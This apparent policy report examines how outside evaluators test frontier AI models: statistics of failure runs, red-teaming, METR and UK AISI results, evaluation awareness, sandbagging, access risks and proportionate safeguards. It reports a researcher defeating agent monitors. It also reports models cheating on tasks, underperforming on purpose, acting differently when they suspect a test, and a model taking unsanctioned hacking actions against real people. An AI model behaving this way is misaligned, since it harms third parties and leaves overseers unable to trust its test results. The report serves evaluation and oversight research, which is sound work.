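A report should also identify the exact version tested. A month later, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The research organisation Epoch AI identifies this stronger version as the one Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. UK AISI's first results had therefore understated what those partners could already do.

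### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose a model fails a task 100 times out of 100. It may be incapable of the task, or it may succeed rarely and have been unlucky. To find the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible, call the true rate *p* and ask when 100 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

At 95% confidence, then, the model could still succeed about 3% of the time. An attacker who made 50 independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once with probability

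1 − (1 − 0.03)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

A spotless record over 100 trials is thus compatible with a 78% chance that a modestly persistent attacker gets through. Longer runs of failure are more reassuring:

| Trials, all failures | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
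| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may well be zero. The arithmetic also assumes that attempts are independent and equally hard, but a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time, and an attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than calculated. The time needed to retry matters too. A hacker can often retry within minutes, at least until somebody notices, but a failed attempt to grow a virus might waste months. For that reason, a 3% success rate is more worrying in hacking than in biology, though a single success in biology could do far more harm.

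UK AISI ran only ten trials per model on its ranges, so luck could have affected the results considerably. Every model except Mythos scored zero out of ten on Cooling Tower, but any one of them might still have a true success rate as high as 26%. The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because two versions that each succeeded 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. Cooling Tower and the other benchmarks are better evidence that the newer version had improved.

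Evaluators also count success differently. UK AISI reports the average over single attempts. OpenAI, in its own hacking challenges, has reported whether a model solves a problem at least once in 12 tries. A model that succeeds on 20% of its attempts at every challenge would score 20% by UK AISI's method and 93% by OpenAI's. Both measures are valid, and OpenAI's may be closer to what a patient attacker would experience, but a law that sets a threshold has to specify which measure applies.

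### Red-teaming and trials with people

UK AISI's task suites run automatically, so they are easy to repeat on the next model, but they can only find what their designers thought to look for. In expert red-teaming, specialists instead try an attack, see what happens and change their approach.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an unusual test in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, trying to defeat the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not have access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that with that access they would have caught the plan almost immediately, and that current models, which do their hard thinking in writing, would find the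 same feat very difficult.

This was mainly a test of a safeguard, and it found weaknesses that a fixed list of tasks could easily have missed. Its drawback is that a different researcher might have done better or worse, and evaluators cannot calculate a confidence interval for that variation. METR also set AI agents eight open-ended challenges, including breaking into METR's own infrastructure. These are easier to repeat, although someone still has to judge the results.

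Neither method shows how much a model helps a person. To measure that, evaluators run a controlled study in which some people have the model and others do not. METR ran such a study on programming in 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, but afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports the 19% slowdown. The tools are long out of date, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about current models, but the developers' mistake is a good reason to measure help instead of asking people whether they felt helped.

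The same design can test whether a model gives dangerous help, with a harmless laboratory procedure standing in for a harmful one, but it needs many participants to give a clear result. If 12 of 40 novices complete the procedure with the model and 6 of 40 complete it with only a search engine, the success rate doubles from 15% to 30%. Yet the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +33 percentage points, so the model may have made no difference. With 160 people in each group and the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 6 and 24 points. Finding 320 volunteers and enough laboratory space is hard in the few weeks before a release, so developers and evaluators would have to run such studies on earlier models and work out what the results imply for the new one.

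### Who tested what in 2026

METR published evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts model access and computing credits from developers.

The June test shows how much a result can depend on scoring. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. If METR counted cheating as failure, which is its standard practice, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counted cheating as success, the time horizon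 was over 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. If it excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. For comparison, METR had estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025, using an older set of tasks.

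OpenAI gave METR substantial help, including a "railfree" version of the model, the model's unedited written reasoning and a guide to setting up its coding harness. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information, and that the public should not rely on the exercise as formal oversight.

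In another, broader project between February and March, METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, drawing on confidential information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR ran a second round of assessments from August to October.

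CAISI has done more testing but discloses less about it. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which MeriTalk dates to August 2024 and which the parties have since renegotiated. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

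It has few resources for that job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. People outside government can't tell how good the center's private work is. Some of its output still appears through companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of tests from the AI company Scale that should help government agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry.

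UK AISI tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its published work on Mythos is easier to check than anything CAISI has released lately because AISI reported the number of runs and the token budgets, though not how many days the testers had. Ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each can use a billion tokens for one model on one range, so even the automated part takes a while, and elicitation takes longer. A separate US review asks participating developers for up to 30 days with certain models, about as long as the European Code allows, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

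### An outside check on Anthropic's claim about Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics suspected the company was exaggerating, especially since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed about as good on several benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence in June and considered finding flaws separately from exploiting them.

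Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploitation benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Sceptics had missed the gap between the two models partly because some scores came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference. Harder ones, such as ExploitGym, which contains 898 real vulnerabilities, did show one.

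The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and a well-funded search with an older model would have found more flaws too. In curl, a widely used code library that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than those tools. Other users were more impressed, and Epoch AI thinks the main gains were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

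The review supports about half of Anthropic's claim. Evaluators could test the other half fairly by giving Mythos and its predecessor the same code and budget, then counting the expert-confirmed flaws each one finds.

Epoch AI worked from public evidence, so Anthropic had no say in its conclusions. But Epoch AI often had to accept other people's measurements without checking them, including some from the developers. One of the benchmarks that raised Mythos's score most was Anthropic's own.

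### What access permits, and what it puts at risk

Many outside assessments draw on less information than METR's. Brundage and colleagues point out that most rely on public information and public products, which rarely show the exact conditions of a developer's tests or whether anyone played down bad results.

An evaluator with access only to the public interface can test the product as ordinary customers use it, with safeguards on. This is the right way to test whether the filters work, but a poor way to find out what the model could do for someone who gets past them or steals the weights. To test that, the evaluator needs a version without safeguards.

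Evaluators can use a developer's internal data to learn things they could not learn from prompting alone, such as how the developer uses the model before release and whether the developer's own tests support its claims. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. When METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from automated research, it also received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's account relied heavily on unpublished evidence, so readers of the public version could not have checked much of it.

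Every kind of access also creates security risks, whether through theft or a contractor's carelessness. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on published research, known incidents and discussions with 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. Google supported the project. The paper's matrix rates most combinations of access type and security risk as low, medium or high. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access.

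| Access | What the evaluator gets | Risks that RUSI's matrix rates high |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Answers to prompts, sometimes with the model's raw reasoning | Bypassing of safeguards |
| Reading the model's internals | Weights, design and internal activity | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals | Fine-tuning; altered safety controls | Tampering; bypassing of safeguards; use in real attacks; access that outlasts the test |
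| Configuration | Standing instructions and settings | None |
| Training data | Data and training methods | Reconstruction of the model's abilities; accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Test findings and known weaknesses | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and environment | Code execution and network connections | Access that outlasts the test |
| Computing infrastructure | Servers and hardware details | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts the test |

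Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access, because an intruder could plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user. They stress that the ratings in their risk matrix are indicative. The matrix also doesn't account for how much an evaluator's access adds to existing risk. For example, queries are rated high-risk for bypassing safeguards, but any paying customer can send queries, so denying them to a vetted tester for that reason would make little sense.

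Developers can reduce most of these risks while still allowing outside tests. Hurel and colleagues recommend recording every session, running background checks on staff, issuing credentials that expire automatically and using secure environments that block data export. Requiring weights to stay on the developer's machines would have blocked the route by which Meta's LLaMA leaked.

The developer can also make the dangerous changes itself. OpenAI removed safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol and let METR query the result over the internet, which gave METR much of the benefit of altering the model without the power to do so. Fine-tuning could work similarly if the evaluator supplied the training examples and the developer ran the training on its own machines. The evaluator would have to trust that the developer had followed its instructions, and would need some internal records to check.

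## How far test results can be trusted

An evaluator can run a test correctly and still get the wrong answer. If a law makes a model's release depend on a test, its drafters need to know how often that test is wrong, and in which direction.

Suppose evaluators test 100 models, ten of which could help someone take over a hospital's network. If the test catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags nine of the 90 harmless models, 83 models pass, and two of them (2.4%) are dangerous. If the evaluators do a worse job of drawing out the models' abilities and catch only four of the ten, 87 models pass, and six of them (7%) are dangerous. A model that passes is now nearly three times as likely to be dangerous, but a regulator who saw only the results probably wouldn't notice, because the number of passes would rise only from 83 to 87.

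### What a success or a failure proves

If a model breaks into a test network without cheating, it can break into similar networks. If it fails, the evaluator has learned only that it failed with the instructions, tools and budget it was given. The failure is good evidence that the model lacks the ability only if a determined attacker could not have got better results from the model. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) points out that release decisions often treat a low score as evidence that the ability is absent, without considering this condition.

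Successes need checking too, because models sometimes cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. In one hacking test, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and the attempt set off a security alert. Testers would score that run as a failure, even though what the model tried is more worrying than many successes.

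The points above concern ability, or what a model can do. Evaluators also test propensity, or what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it lies, takes forbidden shortcuts or leaves its sandbox. A single success can show that a model has an ability, but a single honest answer shows very little about its honesty, because propensity means how often a model behaves a certain way and under what conditions.

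### Weak elicitation and unsuitable tasks

Some of the best evidence on elicitation comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which testers tried to tell models that were hiding their abilities from honest ones. When the testers fine-tuned the models on a single correct answer to a test question, the scores of honest models sometimes rose as well. Since those models weren't hiding anything, ordinary prompting had probably understated what they could do.

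Poor tools can have the same effect. Anthropic asked expert teams to use Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks, one of them involving viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that the teams had "significant operational issues", partly because of the software around the model. A team with better software might have done better. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the virus scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. They may have misjudged how much it helped them, as METR's programmers did badly with AI.

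Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's next biological threshold, but asked what higher number would have counted as reaching it. The question is fair because, if nobody sets that number beforehand, whoever interprets the result makes the decision, even when the measurement is accurate.

Test tasks may also differ too much from real use. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The test measured how well the model could run an online influence campaign on simulated people, who may be easier or harder to persuade than real ones. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly for that reason and partly because the test appeared saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top to be told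 apart. The caution is reasonable, but a law would have to specify what happens after an inconclusive result. Otherwise a developer could treat a score in that range as no finding.

A saturated test can still show that a model is at least as capable as the hardest task it completed, but it can't show the limit of the model's ability. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5 and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but relied partly on past trends and a little extra evidence from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) based its main finding on one demanding task, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in and an interview with a researcher. As models saturate the tests, outside evaluators depend more on what the developer tells them.

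Leaked questions make a model seem more capable than it is, while weak elicitation makes it seem less capable. If a model has seen the answers in its training data, or can look them up online, its score partly reflects recall or lookup. A model that can solve 40% of a benchmark's problems, but has seen the answers to 30% of them, would score about 58% (0.7 × 40% + 30%). If the benchmark tests for dangerous capabilities, a regulator might then impose stricter safeguards than the model needs. But on a test of honesty or accuracy, a leak would help a developer show off its model, so regulators can't assume that leaks always lead to too much caution.

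### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how it behaves, in 96% of cases. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also gives this figure. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 voices suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

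The 96% figure doesn't mean that 96% of the results are wrong, because the model may suspect a test and still behave as usual, just as a shop assistant may serve a suspected inspector like any other customer. The evidence conflicts on whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. When peralice added a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Telling a model that it is in a test is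 also different from letting it guess. Still, the fall from 34% to 7% is large enough that a low cheating score on an obvious trap should not reassure anyone.

Other studies found smaller effects. Anthropic reported only modest behavioural effects in Sonnet 5, although the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. That may explain some of the disagreement, since a newer model could have gained the ability to act on recognising a test when older models could only recognise one.

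Counting how often a model writes that it suspects a test would miss any recognition it doesn't express. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, it could tell which was which more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier might be picking up differences in style that the models never use, so the result shows that the information is present but not whether it affects behaviour.

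In 43% of the behavioural test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, tools used by Anthropic's reviewers linked the model's internal recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without those estimates, readers can't correct the overall result for this effect. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

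Recognizing that it is being tested affects a model's results differently in ability and propensity tests. In an ability test, the evaluator wants the model's best effort, so recognition spoils the result mainly if the model holds back. In a propensity test, recognition alone can spoil the result, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that it can do this in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks somebody is watching, or badly because it thinks the consequences aren't real.

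The second possibility caused harm in July 2026. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

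Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. That seems right, since a model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation can do damage. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better in these tests, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they recognise the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

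### Models that underperform on purpose

A model could also fail an ability test deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. So far this is mostly a worry about what models could do. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), UK AISI's December 2025 trends report found that models can underperform when prompted to, but found no evidence that they attempt it spontaneously. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company found no cases either. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

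Researchers study sandbagging by giving a model a reason to fail. In one test from *Propensities Please* (2026), the model has a goal of helping as many users as possible. It learns that it has answered ten questions correctly and that one more correct answer would lead to the removal of some of its abilities. The researchers count a wrong answer as sandbagging only if a second AI model reads the transcript and classifies the failure as deliberate. This avoids confusing sandbagging with ignorance, but it could miss a model that kept its intention out of its written reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what that reasoning contains.

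Taylor and colleagues ran a harder and more realistic exercise. One team fine-tuned five models, two of which scored lower on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, each had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test, to prove that it still had the ability. The other three didn't hide any ability, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the testers. A second team, which didn't know which models were which, had 160 person-hours to investigate them without training them.

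The testers classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly labeled all three honest models as sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to fine-tune the models, they classified two of the five correctly, which is still below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

This is a poor result for detection, but it comes from only five models and one team of testers. The sandbagging models were also unusual because researchers had trained the behaviour into them directly, so they didn't need to reason about it in writing, where a monitor might have caught them. A model that sandbagged without such training might be easier to catch if it had to reason in writing, or harder if it adapted to the testers' methods.

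Doctors who suspect that a patient is faking memory loss can ask multiple-choice questions and check whether the patient does worse than someone guessing. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing produces 12 or fewer correct answers only about once in a thousand tests, so anyone who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour answers in particular positions rather than avoid the right ones, so they didn't score suspiciously low. A normal score on this check is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't deliberately underperforming.

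### What evaluators can do, and where it stops working

The most useful remedy is to fine-tune the model before testing it. In an experiment by Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It also raised some honest models' scores, so a higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This hardly matters for most safety rules, because the regulator can set safeguards based on what the model can do without knowing why it scored low at first.

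However, fine-tuning revealed the models' hidden abilities only when it matched the test. Training them on other tasks, or training them not to refuse requests, did not work. This is a problem in biology, where evaluators may be unable to safely write down a correct demonstration of the dangerous task. The test questions in the experiment also had clear right answers, while much of the dangerous work that concerns regulators is open-ended. Finally, hidden abilities may be easier to reveal in models trained to require a password than in models that deliberately underperform.

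Evaluators can keep their tasks secret, which stops developers from training on the answers. But secrecy makes it harder for a developer to challenge a faulty question, and a task may not stay secret once the evaluator has sent it to a model on the developer's servers. A secret task can also look as artificial as a public one, so secrecy does little to prevent a model from recognizing that it is being tested.

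Using several evaluators helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose two evaluators each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent and a model is treated as dangerous when either flags it, they miss only 4% of the dangerous models but wrongly flag 19% of the harmless ones. If they use the same software and task designs, they will tend to miss the same models, so adding the second evaluator helps much less.

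Inspecting a model's internal activity could reveal things that its behaviour does not show. In the sandbagging experiment, classifiers trained to recognise deception worked better than reading transcripts, but the honest models' double negatives set off false alarms. Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signal that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Ivanov quotes an Anthropic system card in which suppressing one such signal moderately increased misaligned behaviour, so the ordinary test had apparently made that model look somewhat better than it was. This method gives an estimate of how much evaluation awareness distorts a result, which cheema wants Anthropic to publish. However, it requires access to the model's internals, and suppressing one signal may not remove all of the model's awareness that it is being tested.

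A regulator can also add a safety margin by applying stricter safeguards to models that score somewhat below the danger threshold. The margin should depend on the test's known error. If fine-tuning usually raises scores on a test by ten points, a model tested without it should face the stricter rules once it comes within ten points of the threshold. This also gives developers a reason to allow deeper access, because a more thorough test would justify a smaller margin. A margin can't correct for a model that hides its ability completely, and it can't be set on a saturated test, because the scores no longer distinguish more capable models from less capable ones.

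### Why imperfect tests can still support a law

Tests can miss dangerous models and flag harmless ones, but a regulator without tests still has to choose a policy, such as allowing every model or holding every model back. The decision to write tests into law should therefore depend on whether their mistakes would do more harm than those policies.

For the 100 imaginary models, we assume that releasing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as holding back a harmless one, and that holding back a dangerous model does no harm.

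| Policy | Dangerous models released | Harmless models held back | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| Hold everything back | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Use a test that catches 8 of the 10 | 2 | 9 | 49 |
| Add a safety margin, to catch 9 of the 10 | 1 | 18 | 38 |
| Use a weak test that catches 4 of the 10 | 6 | 9 | 129 |

The reasonably good test misses a fifth of the dangerous models, but using it is still better than releasing every model or holding every model back. Using the weak test is better than releasing every model but worse than holding every model back, so lawmakers who relied on it without knowing its error rate could choose the wrong default.

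The ranking depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. If they were equally bad, releasing everything would do the least harm, and critics of mandatory testing would be right. The safety margin becomes worthwhile when a missed danger is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. Above 72 times, holding everything back would do less harm than relying on any of the tests in the table, and a regulator would want more evidence than a passed test before allowing a release.

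Regulators can also reduce the harm that false alarms do. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it tuned the safeguards conservatively and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and a weaker model then answered the user. That is a nuisance, particularly for a biologist with a legitimate question, but it is far less disruptive than withholding the whole model. A law could likewise respond to a doubtful result with a few more weeks of testing or a temporary limit on one capability, and block a release outright only on stronger evidence. Doubtful results deserve more caution when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because nobody can recall the weights after publication.

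## Matching safety requirements to risk

If evaluators find that a model can break into company networks, someone must still decide what its developer has to do. Most frameworks rely on proportionality, meaning a developer's duties grow with the probability and size of the harm its model adds. A model's general ability is only a rough guide to that harm. For example, a model could excel at mathematics but give someone planning a poisoning no more help than a library does, so it would need few safeguards against poisoning.

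### Added risk

Suppose that people make 1,000 attempts a year at some kind of attack, and 0.1% of them succeed without a model's help. That is one success. A capable model raises the rate to 0.5%, or five successes, so it adds four. A safeguard that stops 90% of those four leaves 0.4. A weaker model that raises the rate only to 0.12% adds 0.2 with no safeguard at all. A proportionate rule would require the safeguard for the capable model and might leave the weaker one alone. In general:

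added harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × share of added successes that safeguards miss × harm per success

The last term, the harm from each success, can change the conclusion. At 0.2 expected successes a year, the problem is minor if each one costs a company $1 million. But if each one kills 1,000 people, that rate means 200 expected deaths a year, and the weaker model needs safeguards too.

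For most real threats, nobody has good numbers on how many people try or how often they would succeed. Biology is the hardest case because known attempts are rare and failures usually stay secret, so analysts can only guess. Hacking is easier to study because attacks are common and leave records. A model might increase the number of attempts as well as the success rate. If it raised the number of successes in 1,000 attempts from one to five, it would add four. If attempts also doubled to 2,000, there would be ten successes, and the model would have added nine.

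Tests of the model fill only part of the gap. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, warns that benchmark scores have no clear relationship to real-world harm. The 90% figure for the safeguard is easier to measure, but it can change suddenly. The number of added successes rises back towards four if somebody publishes a way around the safeguard, or if the developer publishes the model's weights, because users can then remove the safeguard themselves.

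The result also depends on what "without the model" means. For biology, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares the help a model gives to novices with the tools available in 2021. A developer might prefer to compare its model with whatever its rivals already offer. Suppose ten companies in turn release models that each raise the success rate by 0.04 percentage points over the previous best model. Each release adds only 0.4 successes a year, so each company could argue for weak safeguards, but together the ten releases add four. A fixed baseline counts the combined increase, although it sometimes requires safeguards on a model that barely changes what attackers can do.

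Comparing a model with whatever is freely available at the time makes more sense for theft. METR's template reserves its strongest protection of weights for models at least as good as freely downloadable ones, since a thief has little reason to steal a worse model.

### From a threat to evidence that a safeguard works

OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of some harms, but developers mostly act on simpler judgements. They describe a threat, set a capability threshold at which it becomes serious, specify safeguards for models that reach it and look for evidence that the safeguards work.

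| Step | Hacking (OpenAI) | Biology (METR's template) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Attackers break into well-protected systems | A non-expert makes a weapon that kills more than 100 people |
| Capability threshold | The model finds unknown flaws and exploits them in many such systems without step-by-step guidance | The model gives expert-level guidance that significantly raises a non-expert's chance of success |
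| Safeguards | Protection during development; filters and monitoring; greater capability for vetted defenders | Secure weights; identity checks; filters and refusals; no public release of weights |
| Evidence | Automated attacks on the safeguards; outside testing of the most capable models | Independent checks of security; thousands of hours of attempts to get past the safeguards |

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at the Critical level for hacking, the first of the company's models to reach it. OpenAI had suspected this in August and then ran more evaluations. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't release a model at the lower High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Those earlier safeguards make sense for hacking because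 a model that can break into well-protected systems might also be able to escape its developer's systems.

People could disagree about what counts as "many well-protected systems" in OpenAI's threshold. METR's template instead sets its hacking tiers by how long a challenge would take a median expert. A model reaches the first tier if it can solve eight-hour challenges half the time. The second tier starts at 40 hours and requires the developer to protect the weights against sophisticated state attackers and give the full capability only to highly vetted users. The newer Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's 20-hour network attack in six of ten attempts, so it would probably be in the first tier. A number makes such disputes easier to settle, but someone still has to estimate how long the task would take a person.

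METR's biological threshold has no such number. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had each decided, as a precaution, that their model might have reached an equivalent threshold. The template therefore presumes that any model with similar scores on biology benchmarks has reached it, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study with people, suggests otherwise. This is a reasonable default, but it relies on three companies' uncertain judgments. If they were too cautious or not cautious enough, every developer that copies the threshold will repeat their mistake.

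The evidence in the biology column is also weaker than it looks. METR's template would have the developer verify that testers cannot find a universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, in thousands of hours of attacks. If testers find none in 3,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence (3 ÷ 3,000). At that rate, members of the public with equal skill would find about 100 in 100,000 hours. Passing this test is a good reason to release a model, provided the developer keeps monitoring it and repairs the safeguards quickly.

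METR's template requires robust safeguards against biological attacks, but in the first hacking tier it requires developers to make only a "best-effort" attempt to train the model to refuse harmful requests and to filter its outputs. This difference fits the formula, because a successful biological attack could do far more harm than a successful hacking attack. That reasoning may not hold for hacking attacks on power grids or hospitals.

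### Who should write the requirements

The EU Code of Practice sets rules for how developers choose their thresholds but leaves the choice to them. METR's template, which draws mainly on the Code, shows how a company could follow it. The developer begins assessing risk when it starts the main training run. It always considers four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also looks for others specific to the model.

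For each danger, the developer studies past incidents and outside research, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with tiers it defined beforehand, leaving a margin in case the tests missed something or a safeguard fails. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again before going further.

METR's template also sets a timetable for testing. The developer runs lighter tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubles, and again before it gives the model new tools. A full assessment comes before release and then usually every six months for the most capable model on the market.

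The Code does not prescribe the tiers or the safeguards, so two companies could follow the same process and set very different limits. It does require at least one tier that the developer's current models have not reached. METR does not claim that the safeguards in its template would reduce risk to an acceptable level.

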